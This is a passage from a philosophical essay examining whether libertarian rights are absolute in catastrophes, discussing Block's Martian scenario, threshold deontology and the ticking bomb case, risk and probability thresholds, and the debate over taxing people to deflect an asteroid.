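Block had by then written his own version of that case. Block (2010), in *Is There an “Anomalous” Section of the Laffer Curve?*, begins with a puzzle about the Laffer curve, which relates the tax rate to the revenue a government collects. At very high rates people work less or hide their income, so a cut in the rate can increase revenue. A libertarian wants lower taxes and a state with less money, but on the upper part of the curve he cannot have both. Block finds the same problem in legalising drugs, which the state could then tax, and in abolishing conscription. He assumes that the United States would have fought longer in Vietnam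 with a volunteer army, because conscription provoked the protests that helped end the war.

Block then supposes that the American government uses the extra money or the volunteer army to attack Mars, and the Martians destroy the earth in return. He asks whether a libertarian should still support the reforms, and answers that "justice though the heavens fall" cannot be all there is to libertarianism. He calls the non-aggression principle a first approximation, good enough for most cases, and says that libertarianism in its developed form is a theory of punishment. Libertarians tell a would-be murderer that, as libertarians, they do not care whether he goes ahead, but that if he does they will punish him to the full extent of the law. As moralists, they may also condemn him.

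So some libertarians stop the tax cut and save the earth. They have in effect stolen the money taxpayers would have kept. Block would hold a ticker-tape parade for them and then punish them, and he expects them to welcome the punishment because they still revere the principle they broke.

Block gives up the claim that violating a right is never permissible, but he keeps the other two, since the taxpayers are still entitled to their money and the rescuers still answer for taking it. This goes beyond Rothbard, who left Smith's choice to Smith, because Block calls violating the right legitimate and even heroic. He is less willing to make moral judgments as a libertarian in a later article, *Missile* (2024), where he says that a man who watches swimmers drown and will not throw them a life preserver commits no crime, and that whether the man has a moral duty to help is a question outside libertarianism.

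Block's other example is the telephone scene in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). A call from a coin-operated telephone could prevent a nuclear war, but nobody has any coins. The officer who wants to make the call asks a soldier to shoot open a Coke machine, and the soldier objects that it is private property. He does shoot it, after warning the officer that he will have to answer to the Coca-Cola Company if he does not get through to the President. Block thinks that audiences are laughing at the non-aggression principle, and that they have a point. On his theory the soldier may shoot, but somebody will have to pay serious damages, and the officer would have to answer to the company even if he reached the President.

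Block describes this in Kant's terms as a change from a categorical imperative to a hypothetical one, but the label fits poorly. A hypothetical imperative is an instruction for reaching a goal someone already has, such as "shoot the machine if you want the coins." Block's rule is that whoever breaks the machine must pay for it, whatever his goal, which sounds much more categorical.

### Why punish a hero?

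Block reports an objection from David Gordon, a philosopher and fellow follower of Rothbard, who asks why the man who shoots the Coke machine should be punished if he is truly a hero. Block can only answer that the man violated the non-aggression principle, and he admits that this is "not fully convincing" because violating the principle was good in this case.

Block would have a better answer if he separated damages, which repair the victim's loss, from punishment, which imposes a further loss on the offender. The owner of the Coke machine did nothing to bring on the war, and there is no reason why he in particular should pay to prevent it. He deserves the price of a new machine even if the soldier was right to shoot the old one. But it does not follow that the soldier should suffer anything. If a grateful public collected the money for him, the owner would have no further complaint, whereas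 punishment would not serve its purpose if the public bore it on the soldier's behalf. Block speaks of damages for the machine and of the full extent of the law for the tax, and he endorses what he calls the "rather Draconian" libertarian theory of punishment, which Rothbard summarized as a tooth, or two teeth, for a tooth. Under the two-teeth version, people who had kept a national tax in force might owe twice the amount, which they could never pay.

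Punishment could also deter the rescues that Block admires. He says he knows no better way to get people to obey the non-aggression principle than to threaten violators with punishment. If the threat deterred the rescuers, the Martians would destroy the earth. It probably would not deter them, since they, like Kant's drowning sailor, would die if they did nothing. But Block also applies his theory to everyday rescues. On his view, a passer-by who shoves a man out of the path of a truck and breaks his arm commits assault, and the man may sue. Block concedes that some people would help only if they ran no legal risk.

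A deeper problem with telling murderers that libertarians do not care what they do, so long as libertarians can punish them for it, is that it suggests anyone may violate a right if he wants to badly enough and accepts the punishment. Block avoids this by adding a condition. He says it is appropriate to violate a right if the consequences are "great enough in terms of rights violations" and the violator bears the penalty. He does not indicate where that threshold lies, and his cases do not suggest a high one. He would allow a man to drag someone away from a bridge and hold him captive for a day to prevent his suicide.

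Killing is the hardest test. Block retells a story about Nazis who threaten to kill every Jew in a town unless the town hands over one person to be executed. He says the rabbi should offer himself or find a volunteer, and since a volunteer consents, nobody in the town violates his rights. *Risking Aggression* (2010), a reply to Block in the same journal, considers the case where nobody volunteers. If the townspeople choose an unwilling victim by lot, they violate the non-aggression principle, but Block's theory would seem to permit it as long as they accepted punishment afterwards. Few of Rothbard's followers would go that far, but only the theory's unstated threshold rules this out.

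*Risking Aggression* argues that Block did not need a new theory, because the victim's wishes determine whether there is a violation. Shooting the Coke machine to save the world wrongs its owner only if he would rather keep the machine. A rescuer who cannot ask him takes a risk, much as an entrepreneur does, and earns a parade or a punishment depending on what the owner wanted, but not both from the same person. This is an attractive account of ordinary rescues. A man who pulls a swimmer out of the water needs no pardon if the swimmer wanted to be saved, because he has committed no assault.

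It is much less attractive when the owner says no. *Risking Aggression* then holds that nobody can call the shooting an improvement, since the owner is worse off and no one can compare his loss with other people's gains. Many economists of Rothbard's school hold that such comparisons are impossible, and their doctrine may be a useful caution against officials who claim to measure happiness. Here it implies that we cannot say whether losing a vending machine is a smaller loss than the death of everyone on earth. I doubt that many people who accept the doctrine in economics would accept that conclusion.

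### The second ultimatum

Block makes the case harder for his theory by having the Martians send another message. They will still allow the parade, but they will destroy the planet after all if the earthlings punish the libertarians who saved it or harm them in any way.

In the body of the paper, Block says that this is too much for him. He must either accept the destruction of the planet or give up the punishment theory, and he knows of no knockout argument that would let him avoid the choice. In a footnote he makes the choice, writing that he is still enough of an extremist to tell the Martians to "go take a hike", and that justice though the heavens fall "can be put off only for so long".

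Block is willing to conscript people to save the earth, but he would let it be destroyed rather than excuse those who conscripted them. It is strange to be an absolutist about punishment but not about conscription, since failing to punish a kidnapper is surely a lesser wrong than kidnapping. If the stakes can justify the greater wrong, Block needs a reason why they cannot justify the lesser one, and he offers none.

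Rothbard's version would have served Block better, because it lets the victim pardon the offender. Most of the taxpayers in the story would presumably forgive the people who saved their lives, especially if prosecuting them would bring the Martians back. When a victim freely gives up his claim, nobody violates his rights, so the earth could survive the second ultimatum without any breach of libertarian law. Block overlooks this because he writes as if "we" did the punishing, but on libertarian premises each taxpayer holds his own claim and can drop it.

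The pardon fails only if somebody refuses to give it. Suppose one taxpayer insists on his day in court even though everyone will die as a result. To save the earth, someone would have to stop him by force, which violates his right to redress. Block's theory would allow that if the person who stopped him were later punished, but the Martians have forbidden that punishment as well. The absolutist must then either let the earth be destroyed or drop the claim that violators always answer for what they did. No real catastrophe is much like a threat that requires one vindictive man to keep silent, so an absolutist who keeps that claim gives up very little in practice. Block's refusal, however, would let the earth be destroyed even if every taxpayer were ready to forgive.

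### Caplan's charge

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University who had often debated Block, responded on Econlib within weeks. He said that Block had added "a strange new epicycle to libertarian absolutism". The word "epicycle" now often means an ad hoc repair to a theory, after the extra circles that ancient astronomers used to make their model of the planets match what they saw. Caplan thinks that every absolute moral theory, apart from trivial ones such as "always do the right thing", is open to devastating counterexamples. He treats libertarianism as only a presumption, and asked why Block didn't just do the same, having admitted that his new theory failed against a revised Martian.

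The charge of ad hoc repair is only partly fair. A repair is ad hoc if it serves only to remove the example that prompted it. Rothbard had separated the wrongness of Smith's act from his liability almost thirty years earlier, without using the Martian example, and Block applies the distinction to cases about trucks, drowning men and Coke machines. Ordinary morality contains something like it too, since most people who would break into a cabin to avoid freezing would also expect to pay for the window.

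Caplan's criticism of how Block uses the distinction is stronger. Once Block allows that sufficiently bad consequences justify violating a right, he has accepted most of what Caplan means by a presumption. Both would stop the tax cut, and neither would let the earth perish to uphold a rule against raising taxes. What remains of Block's absolutism is his insistence on punishment, which he maintains even if the planet is destroyed as a result. As Gordon's question showed, this is the part of his position he has least reason to hold.

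Caplan's own position allows exceptions to all three claims. He can still say that a violator should normally compensate the victim, and he can waive that too if the Martians insist, so neither the second ultimatum nor a third would refute him. But a presumption is only as good as the account of what rebuts it, and his short post gives none. Some libertarians distrust presumptions for this reason. A commenter on the post said that, in his long experience of the movement, people who gave up the non-aggression principle went on to defend wars and the welfare state. Whitmore makes a similar complaint about governments, citing Covid restrictions and the Canadian government's use of emergency powers against protesting truckers.

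These are good reasons to refuse officials a standing emergency power, but they are reasons about consequences. They rest on the prediction that governments will abuse exceptions and do more harm than the exceptions prevent. A libertarian who accepts them can hold ministers and police to a rule without exceptions, and Caplan could agree. However, if the alternative really is the destruction of the earth, the prediction gives the libertarian no reason to keep the rule.

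## The ticking bomb: why absolutists refuse to name a number

Block would honour people who save the earth by violating a right, and then punish them, but he does not say how much has to be at stake. Philosophers have argued about that mostly through the ticking bomb case, in which a hidden bomb will kill N people unless somebody tortures or kills one person. They ask whether any value of N would make the torture or killing permissible.

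In the version familiar from films, the person being interrogated planted the bomb. Absolutist libertarians have little trouble with this case, because he is an aggressor and force that stops his attack is defence. Rothbard went further in *The Ethics of Liberty*, where he would excuse police who tortured a suspect for information if the suspect proved guilty, and treat them as criminals if he did not.

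The hard version of the ticking bomb case involves torturing an innocent person, such as the bomber's daughter if he will talk only when he hears her scream. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an innocent person, B, whose torture would save ten, a thousand, or a million others from a hidden nuclear device. It reports that many people regard a ban on torturing B as a *reductio ad absurdum* of any theory that imposes it.

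### Moore's threshold

Michael Moore, an American legal philosopher, agreed that the ban must give way at some point. In a 1989 article on torture, he called himself a "threshold deontologist". His critic Larry Alexander (2000) explains in *Deontology at the Threshold* that this means nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but once enough people are in danger, the same act becomes permissible and perhaps obligatory. Moore thinks the threshold for torturing an innocent person is very high. It also matters to him that the act prevents something horrible rather than merely making comfortable people better off.

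Moore and Alexander's later article on deontology in the Stanford Encyclopedia lists several questions that threshold deontologists still have to settle. One is whether the threshold is the same for every duty or rises with the gravity of the wrong. If it rises, it takes much less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. A libertarian who wants a threshold will probably want one that rises, since breaking into a shop is a smaller wrong than killing the shopkeeper.

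A threshold also leaves open how to reason once the number of lives at stake has passed it. If the threshold is 1,000 and only consequences matter beyond it, an official who may not kill one person to save 999 may kill 998 people to save 1,000. He could avoid this by requiring 1,000 lives saved for each person killed. But then he would act like a consequentialist who counts each death he causes as equal to 1,000 others, and it is hard to say what is left of the right not to be killed.

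If catastrophe can suspend a prohibition, it can presumably also suspend a freedom, a consequence libertarians may like even less. A bystander normally entitled to stay out of other people's troubles would lose that entitlement once enough lives depended on her.

### Why a thousand?

Alexander's main complaint is that thresholds are arbitrary. In his reply, *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (Moore, 2018), Moore describes this as the worry that thresholds are "alien additions" that defenders of deontology adopt only to escape devastating counterexamples.

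With the threshold of 1,000, if there are 999 people in the building with the bomb, the official must leave B alone, even though they will die. If a courier then walks in, the official may torture B. B has lost his protection, although nothing about him has changed and the courier's life is worth no more than anyone else's. Nor can anyone say why the threshold should be 1,000 and not 900 or 2,000.

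An official could also exploit the threshold. With 999 people in danger, he might invite the courier in himself, torture B, and save all 1,000. The courier comes to no harm and 999 people live who would have died. The official has gained permission to torture by putting one more innocent person in danger.

Defenders usually reply that a boundary can be real even if it is vague. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, but some men are bald. In the same way, two deaths may be too few to justify overriding a right and a million may be enough, even if no exact number separates the two cases.

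Block cannot easily dismiss this reply, because he relies on it himself. In *Response to J.C. Lester on David Friedman on Libertarian Theory* (Block, 2019), he answers the objection that a flashlight shone on a house differs only in power from a laser that would destroy it. Block says we can tell the two apart despite the "gray area" between them. He says the same about the age of consent, and about how close a fist must come to someone's nose before he may defend himself. He leaves unclear cases to courts, preferably private ones. Courts could decide in the same way, afterwards, whether a catastrophe had been large enough.

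Vagueness does not remove the whole difficulty. Floris and Timmer (2025) reject the appeal to vagueness in the debate about whether some threshold gives persons a higher moral status than other animals. In *Arbitrariness and the Threshold for Moral Status*, they argue that crossing a threshold makes only a moderate difference, and that large differences depend on how far a being is from it. Moore could similarly say that torturing B to save 1,001 people would be only just permissible, and that refusing to torture B to save 999 would be only just required, so an official who slightly misjudged the line would not make a terrible mistake.

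Andersson and Werkmäster (2026) also try to make sharp cut-offs less surprising in *Resilience and Sorites in the Normative Domain and Beyond*. They suggest that a sharp cut-off may result from a gradual decline in "resilience", which is roughly how much it would take to overturn a verdict. With ten people in the building, the ban on torturing B would still hold after a large change in the numbers, but with 990, ten more people would overturn it. The ban weakens gradually as the number rises, though the verdict still changes abruptly at 1,000.

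Neither idea stops the official from inviting people in, since he could invite 500 to be sure of reaching the threshold. A threshold deontologist does better to say that people he endangered for this purpose do not count towards it. Most people already think this way about self-defence, and would not excuse a man who provoked an attack so that he could kill his attacker.

That still leaves the question of where the threshold lies. Cook, in a thesis defending the theory, argues that common-sense intuitions can set thresholds that aren't arbitrary. Intuitions can narrow the range, but people who agree that a right holds when two lives are at stake and gives way when a million are may still disagree about 5,000.

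The arbitrariness of any threshold is a poor argument for absolutism in particular, because a consequentialist, who would torture B to save two people, has no threshold to defend either. Someone who rejects every threshold between two and a million still has to choose between never torturing B and torturing him to save two people, and many will find it easier to accept the second than to let a million die. To defend his position, the absolutist has to explain why the number of deaths should not decide the question.

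### Whether deaths add up

One explanation is that deaths do not add up. A wrong is a wrong to somebody, and nobody suffers the sum of the wrongs done to Y and Z. The same seems to be true of harms. A million deaths are then a million separate losses, each as bad for the person who dies as if she had died alone. An official who tells B that a million deaths outweigh his torture is appealing to a combined loss that nobody will suffer. The argument extends Nozick's point about separate lives, and philosophers associate it with John Taurek, who concluded in 1977 that numbers do not count.

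If five deaths are no worse than one, a bystander has no reason to turn a trolley away from five workers and towards one. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that she would also have no reason not to turn it away from one worker and towards five. Few deontologists accept that. Some would toss a coin to decide whom to rescue, or weight the coin to give the larger group a better chance, but many would save the larger group.

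Those who would save the larger group can think that each additional person matters, and that tossing a coin between one and five treats the other four as if they were not there, without believing that any one person suffers the combined loss. An absolutist can agree that numbers count when we choose whom to rescue, because all the people in danger have the same kind of claim on us, and still say that B's claim not to be tortured is of a different kind. This position is much more attractive than Taurek's. But an absolutist who takes it can no longer say that the deaths do not add up, so he needs another reason why a million claims to rescue can never outweigh B's.

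The case against adding up harms is more convincing when the individual harms are small. Hardly anybody would kill a man to spare a million people a headache, since no headache is remotely as serious as his death. In the ticking bomb case, however, each person in the building stands to lose her life, which is at least comparable to what B stands to lose. Even if we compare people one at a time, the comparison sometimes goes against the holder of the right, since someone about to die has far more at stake than the owner of a penny. So the argument might explain why we should not kill one person to save many, but it doesn't support refusing to steal a penny to save the world.

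### Whether rights can conflict

Absolutist libertarians also refuse to weigh one person against a million because they think rights never clash, so there is nothing to weigh. Block makes this argument in his dispute with J. C. Lester, a libertarian philosopher who thinks rights can clash. Block calls a clash of rights something like a logical contradiction. If two rights appear to clash, he says, somebody has specified at least one of them wrongly. He argues that libertarians have only the non-aggression principle and property rights based on homesteading, and that if these cannot settle every dispute, libertarians are "at sea without a rudder".

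This argument works rather well for the ticking bomb. B has a right that the official not torture him. The people in the building have a right that the bomber not kill them, but no right that the official save them by any means available. The official therefore faces no conflict between rights. If he refuses to torture B, he violates nobody's right, and only the bomber is responsible for the deaths.

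Lester understands liberty as the absence of costs that other people impose on us, and he accepts that nobody can avoid imposing some. My lamp sends light onto your land, but a ban on lamps would burden me much more than the light burdens you. In *The Non-Aggression Principle (i.e., Respecting Liberty) is Necessary and Sufficient for Libertarianism*, Lester therefore reads the principle as a rule for minimising aggression. Where impositions clash, he prefers the smaller one, with compensation if that imposition is significant. Taken literally, this rule would let the official torture B, since one act of torture is a smaller imposition than a million murders.

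Block replies that such comparisons would justify far too much. If he valued punching Lester on the nose at $100 and Lester would pay only $80 to avoid it, Block says, the punch would be no violation. He also imagines a town's only heart surgeon, who is about to leave for a holiday of poker and drink when a much-loved inventor falls ill. By the same weighing, the police would have to make the surgeon stay, which Block calls forced labour.

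The punch is a poor example because Lester compares impositions, and Block's wish to hit him is not an imposition on Block. The surgeon example is harder for Lester, though a threshold deontologist could say that one patient's life falls short of the threshold. In *Libertarian Philosophy versus Propertarian Dogma*, Lester replies more generally that Block has a theory of property but no theory of liberty, and mostly restates his assumptions instead of defending them.

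Lester's complaint is fair, but Block's argument has a larger problem. Even if rights never conflict with each other, they can conflict with other things that matter. Moore can argue that the deaths of the people in the building are bad, and that bad enough consequences can outweigh a right, without claiming that those people have a right to be saved by torture. Block could answer that only rights matter to a libertarian judge, but that would limit his argument to what courts should do.

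Consistency also does not show that B's right is absolute. Some deontologists avoid conflicts by writing exceptions into the rule, so that it forbids torturing innocent people unless one of a list of conditions holds. If B's right never covered the case in which a million lives depend on torturing him, there is no conflict in that case either. Block can object that such exceptions look like afterthoughts, but this repeats the complaint about arbitrariness.

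Moore's own answer to Alexander appeals to conflicts between duties. He thinks the most stringent duty prevails, so a threshold would be the point where the duty to save many people becomes more stringent than the duty not to torture one. Thresholds would then be part of the ordinary ranking of duties, not an addition to it. This may satisfy deontologists who believe in a duty to rescue, but followers of Rothbard, who recognise no enforceable duty of that kind, will reply that there is no such duty to rank against the duty not to torture.

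### Who declares the emergency

Many people who would ban torture without exception are not absolutists about killing. They often worry more about what officials would do than about rights. If the law permits torture in an emergency, whoever has the authority to declare an emergency gains the power to torture. Lord Coleridge's question about necessity, "who is to be the judge", is more pressing here than it was in the shipwreck case of Dudley and Stephens, because the judge would be a government holding a prisoner in secret.

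The ticking bomb example also leaves out what makes the real decision difficult. An interrogator does not know for certain that there is a bomb, that the prisoner can lead him to it, or that no quicker method would work. He may not be able to tell a true confession from a false one. The people who want to use force usually hold the evidence that the danger is large enough to justify it, and the prisoner cannot contest that evidence.

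Writers who use the example sometimes extend it to real cases. Fritz Allhoff, who defends torture in idealised cases, says that his argument "paves the way" for justifying it in the real world, partly by eliminating theories such as Kantianism. Absolutists can therefore reasonably suspect that governments will use a concession about an imaginary bomb to justify real torture.

The British Catholic philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe famously held that a decent person would not even consider violating a moral norm to avert a disaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats this as impatience with the question, which is a fair criticism of the view as philosophy. The view makes more sense as advice to a police force, since officers who have never planned for an exception are less likely to decide that they face one.

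But Moore could accept this argument and still think that torturing B would be right if a million lives really did depend on it, so the argument does not refute thresholds themselves. He could support a law that bans torture absolutely, and expect an official who broke it to stand trial and plead the facts. This resembles Rothbard's arrangement for the lifeboat, where nobody has permission in advance and the violator answers for it afterwards.

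Absolutism also leaves somebody with a dangerous decision. Absolutists allow force against aggressors, so an official who can't declare an emergency has a reason to declare his prisoner an aggressor. Rothbard's rule for the police makes the use of force depend on whether the suspect is guilty, which the interrogator has to guess. Rothbard would treat an interrogator who guesses wrong as a criminal. That is a real safeguard, but a threshold deontologist can adopt it too.

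### One chance in a thousand

So far the bomb has been certain to go off. Suppose instead that there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is real, and that it would kill a million people if it were. Does this risk count as 1,000 deaths, or as none until the danger becomes likely?

The simplest answer is to multiply the probability of the disaster by the number of deaths. A one-thousandth chance of a million deaths gives an expected toll of 1,000, which would just reach the threshold used above. But a 1 in 8 million chance of killing all eight billion people alive also gives 1,000 expected deaths, so a faint rumour about a sufficiently terrible weapon would justify torturing B. Philosophers call a decision theory "fanatical" when it lets tiny probabilities of enormous stakes decide what to do. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) discusses this problem for people who are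 unsure which moral theory is true and weigh each theory's verdict by its probability.

Ignoring small chances avoids fanaticism, but then whether a danger counts depends on how it is divided up. Suppose the police know that a bomb is in one of 1,000 towns but not which one. The chance of an explosion in any given town is 1 in 1,000, small enough to ignore, even though an explosion somewhere is certain. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) discusses this difficulty as partition sensitivity.

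These puzzles do not trouble an absolutist, because he would not torture B even if the explosion were certain. But he faces a similar puzzle about his own prohibition. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010), the American philosopher Michael Huemer, a libertarian who rejects absolutism, supposes that some kind of act is always wrong, whatever the consequences, and asks what to do about an act that only *might* be of that kind.

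Huemer considers three answers to the question of how likely an act must be to violate an absolute prohibition before it is forbidden. If any chance at all is enough, almost everything becomes wrong. Someone who thinks breaking a promise is always wrong could never rule out that her next act would break a promise she had forgotten. If only certainty is enough, the prohibition almost never applies, because we are almost never certain. The third answer is a threshold of probability, above which the act is absolutely wrong and below which good consequences may justify it.

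An absolutist who permits some risk of punishing the innocent has to name a number after all. Suppose a court may punish a defendant if the chance that he is innocent is below 5%. A judge has two defendants, each with a 4% chance of being innocent. She may punish either one, whatever she does about the other, but the chance that at least one is innocent is nearly 8%. If the absolute prohibition is on running more than a 5% risk of punishing an innocent person, she may not punish both. Yet Huemer thinks it plausible that if two acts are each permissible regardless of the other, doing both must be permissible.

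A stricter standard of proof only postpones the problem. Huemer imagines a court that convicts only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the threshold. With a 5% threshold, that is 1 in 20,000. Over two million trials, the court could still expect to punish up to 100 innocent people. An absolutist who adds up the risks across all trials must close the courts. If he lets each judge add up only her own, the standard of proof for a defendant will depend on her earlier convictions.

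The absolutist might instead limit the risk to each individual. Nobody may face more than, say, a 10% chance of having his rights violated, however many people share the risk. Huemer replies with a case in which a soldier can end a just war in several ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants, and destroy it with a nuclear missile. Each inhabitant faces a 10% risk. The rule forbids the shot and allows the missile, although the missile is certain to kill a million innocent people.

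Matt Zwolinski, another libertarian philosopher, raises a similar dilemma for Rothbard. In *Six Reasons Libertarians Should Reject the Non-Aggression Principle*, he argues that an absolute ban on aggression must permit either all risks until they cause harm or no risks at all. Block denies this because he distinguishes mere risks from threats. A person walking down the street might faint and fall on someone, but he is not threatening anybody. Block admits a grey area between risks and threats, so he also has a threshold, though his depends on the danger to the victim rather than the good a violation would do.

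Followers of Rothbard have a better reply to Huemer. They can say that the prisoner's rights depend on whether he planted the bomb, not on anyone's estimate of the odds. If he did not plant it, the official who tortured him violated his rights, however strong the evidence looked, and owes him redress. This reply is consistent and needs no number. But the official has only the odds to go on when he decides whether to torture, and the reply covers only what he will owe if he is wrong.

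*The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* (2026), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, presents a case devised by the philosopher Kacper Kowalczyk. Most deontologists would not push one person off a footbridge to stop a train from killing two. Kowalczyk puts all three people in closed suitcases, one on the bridge and two on the track, so that nobody knows who is where. Each of them then has a 1 in 3 chance of dying if you push and a 2 in 3 chance if you don't, so all three have reason to want you to push.

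Bentham's Bulldog believes that deontologists have no plausible answer. Libertarians have one, although it may not satisfy many people. Pushing the suitcase violates no right if the three agreed to it beforehand, but they have not consented merely because agreeing would have been wise. A libertarian who counted that as consent would also have to accept taxes that a prudent citizen would have agreed to. Still, the case shows that refusing to push can be worse for everyone affected, judged by what they know, which should make an absolutist who appeals to respect for individuals uncomfortable. The case does not apply directly to B, who knows which suitcase he is in.

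### A trivial violation to save everyone

The most serious objection to absolutism concerns trivial violations. An absolutist who forbids every violation must refuse to steal a penny even when the theft would save everyone on earth. Almost nobody finds that refusal honourable, although many people who would torture B think that refusing to torture him is at least honourable.

A contributor to Bleeding Heart Libertarians, a libertarian philosophy blog, gives a reason for making no exception even here. Someone who aggresses against you "only a little" still treats you as a thing he may use without your consent. That is true, and it may explain why even a small theft is wrong. But the contributor grants that this reason would not be decisive if the consequences of refusing to aggress were bad enough. He or she relies on the claim that aggression rarely has better consequences, but in the penny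 case it does.

Zwolinski, writing in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *More on Non-Aggression*, accepts a very strong presumption against coercion but finds it deeply implausible that nothing could rebut it. Huemer similarly says, in a passage that Econlib (2013) quotes, that sufficiently important needs of others may override an individual's rights. He is still a libertarian, because he thinks ordinary moral views about attacking and robbing people lead to radical conclusions when we apply them to governments. He adds that a right of great but finite weight causes no paradox about risk, since a 10% chance of violating it counts a tenth as much as a certain violation. He says it is unclear what evidence favours absolutism over this moderate position. But his method still faces the problem of the faint rumour about the terrible weapon, because a large enough disaster will outweigh any finite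 right, however unlikely the disaster is.

In a direct reply, Block complains that Huemer misunderstands the non-aggression principle and cites no libertarian on it except Ayn Rand, who disowned libertarians. They disagree partly over the word "permissible". For Block, an act is permissible if nobody can properly sue over it, and libertarianism concerns only what the law should be. Calling the theft of the penny impermissible then means that its owner may take the thief to court, not that the thief should let the world end.

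Block's most extreme illustration is a libertarian who enlists as a guard in a Nazi concentration camp. The other guards each murder 100 prisoners a day. He murders 90, saving ten, because his superiors would discover him if he killed fewer. Block calls him both a hero and a murderer. A libertarian court would convict him, and only forgiveness from the heirs of everyone he killed could spare his life.

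The Stanford Encyclopedia questions whether a morality can coherently condemn an act and praise the person who does it, since that person wouldn't know whether to avoid the wrong or seek the praise. Block avoids this problem by treating the condemnation as legal and the praise as moral. But then he and Huemer disagree much less than they seem to. Huemer's paper is about theories that forbid an act regardless of its consequences, while Block's libertarianism, by his own account, forbids nothing in that sense and instead assigns liability. Huemer could agree that whoever takes the penny should pay it back.

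Huemer and Block still differ about what the owner may do. Lester describes a man who takes a car without permission and uses it to ram open the jammed doors of a burning office block. This wrecks the car but lets the people in the building escape, and Lester thinks the man acted morally and owes the owner compensation. Suppose the owner is standing beside the car and refuses to hand over the keys. If Huemer is right that the needs of the people in the building can override the owner's right, the owner may not stop the rescuer. On Block's principles the car is still the owner's, so he may push the rescuer away, as Jones may push Smith out of the lifeboat. Block may praise a rescuer who gets past the owner, but under his principles the owner would have a legal right to stop the rescue during the fire, even if everyone on earth were in the building.

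## The asteroid: taxation when no one is an aggressor

Unlike a ticking bomb, an asteroid is no one's fault, and the people who would be taxed to deflect it did nothing to cause the threat. The right at stake is also a lesser one, since the government would only have to tax them. An absolutist therefore has to refuse a small tax that would save everybody, and cannot propose fighting a wrongdoer instead.

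Alexander Volokh, an American law professor, came close to that refusal in *Asteroid defense and libertarianism*, a February 2011 post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy. He agreed with a fellow contributor that the United States Constitution lets Congress spend tax money on protecting the earth from an asteroid, but he thought there was a good case that the tax would be immoral. He reasoned that an asteroid strike, like lightning or a falling tree, does not obviously violate anyone's rights, and he was not sure that a government may tax people to prevent a harm that violates no right.

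### Volokh's exception

Unlike Rothbard, who condemned every tax, Volokh thinks a government may violate people's rights if doing so protects their rights "to some greater extent". He defends taxes for police, courts and the military on that ground. Theft and murder violate rights, so a tax that prevents enough of them leaves fewer violations overall. An asteroid strike violates no one's rights, so this argument does not justify a tax to prevent one.

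The same reasoning could still justify an asteroid tax indirectly. If news of the asteroid would set off widespread looting, a government could pay for deflection to prevent the looting. Volokh added that this would not apply if the public knew nothing about the impact.

This leads to the peculiar result that officials who discover the asteroid may not tax anyone to stop it if they keep quiet, but may do so once they have announced it and frightened people into looting. They can create their own permission, like the official who invites one more person into the building with the bomb. The tax would also be legitimate as a way to protect the shops, but not as a way to save the shopkeepers' lives.

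Someone who simply wanted as few rights violations as possible should welcome an asteroid that killed everyone, because it would end theft, murder and taxation forever. Volokh can avoid this conclusion by treating the prevention of violations as an excuse for infringing rights, not as a goal. But then he has to explain why preventing thefts can excuse a tax when preventing everyone's death cannot.

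### The reductio and the replies

Bryan Caplan, Block's critic, once used the asteroid case against Volokh as a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that refutes a view by showing that it leads to an absurd conclusion. Volokh answered that this "doesn't work against someone who's willing to be absurd", and that he might accept the conclusion. He admitted that the conclusion made him uncomfortable, as did his view that patents are highly useful but morally unjustifiable, and said he was open to persuasion.

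A person can answer a reductio in this way when its conclusion is only very hard to believe, as Volokh's is, but not when it is a contradiction. In a discussion at The Non Sequitur, a blog about arguments, a reader called Jem suggested that rejecting an argument that depends on an intuition may be reasonable for someone who does not share the intuition, but would be irrational for someone who does. Volokh's discomfort suggests that he shares the intuition behind Caplan's example at least in part. If so, he has to give up either the intuition or his principle, and the example alone does not settle which.

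Caplan gave his own answer in The Politic's *An Interview with Bryan Caplan, Professor of Economics at George Mason University*, where the interviewer supposed that an asteroid was about to hit New York. Caplan said that if private charity could not deal with it, a small amount of money would save many lives, which would be "a very convincing exception". He added that a government should interfere only on strong evidence that the benefits are at least five times the costs, a number his post against Block lacked. His example was a doctor who could save five patients by killing a passer-by for his organs, but he forbids that killing, so a five-to-one ratio cannot be enough to justify killing someone. Caplan needs a ratio that rises with the gravity of the wrong, which is one of the options Moore and Alexander describe for thresholds.

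Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, attacked Volokh in a post called *Empirical Proof That America's Libertarians Are Completely Insane*. He took the remark about looting to mean that it would be immoral even to warn people of the asteroid, because a warning would cause looting. TaxProf Blog listed nine posts by other writers in the argument that followed, four of them by DeLong.

Robert Murphy, an economist of Rothbard's school, replied in the Mises Institute's *Empirical Evidence That Brad DeLong Is Completely Obtuse*. He pointed out, correctly, that Volokh had said nothing against warnings and had only described when a tax might prevent greater rights violations than it involved. But Murphy rejects that exception and Volokh's defence of taxes for police and courts. His position is therefore stricter than the one DeLong called insane, because he would oppose the tax even if looting were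 expected.

Murphy then supposed that Martians threatened to blow up the earth unless its people tortured 1,000 infants to death. He asked whether DeLong could at least understand somebody who refused. Most people could, which shows that they don't think saving the earth justifies every act without a second thought. It does not show that they should refuse a tax, because a threshold deontologist can hesitate to torture the infants and still impose the tax without hesitation.

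Murphy also compared the asteroid tax to killing a man for his organs to save three others from natural deaths. But the man dies for other people's benefit, while the taxpayer loses some money and survives because of the tax. Nozick's objection that a person sacrificed for the social good does not get the benefit therefore fails here. The absolutist can still rightly complain that the taxpayer did not consent, but this is a much weaker complaint than that of the man killed for his organs.

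### Calling the case unlikely

Many libertarians would rather dismiss the asteroid case as unrealistic. *A Note on the Libertarian Asteroid Dilemma* (2011), a post on a social-democratic blog, replies that a case only has to be possible to test an ethical theory. In a passage quoted by EconLog (2014), Huemer similarly calls it a logical error to refuse to reason from imagined examples. The absolutist claims that his principle holds in every case, so one possible case in which it gives the wrong answer refutes it.

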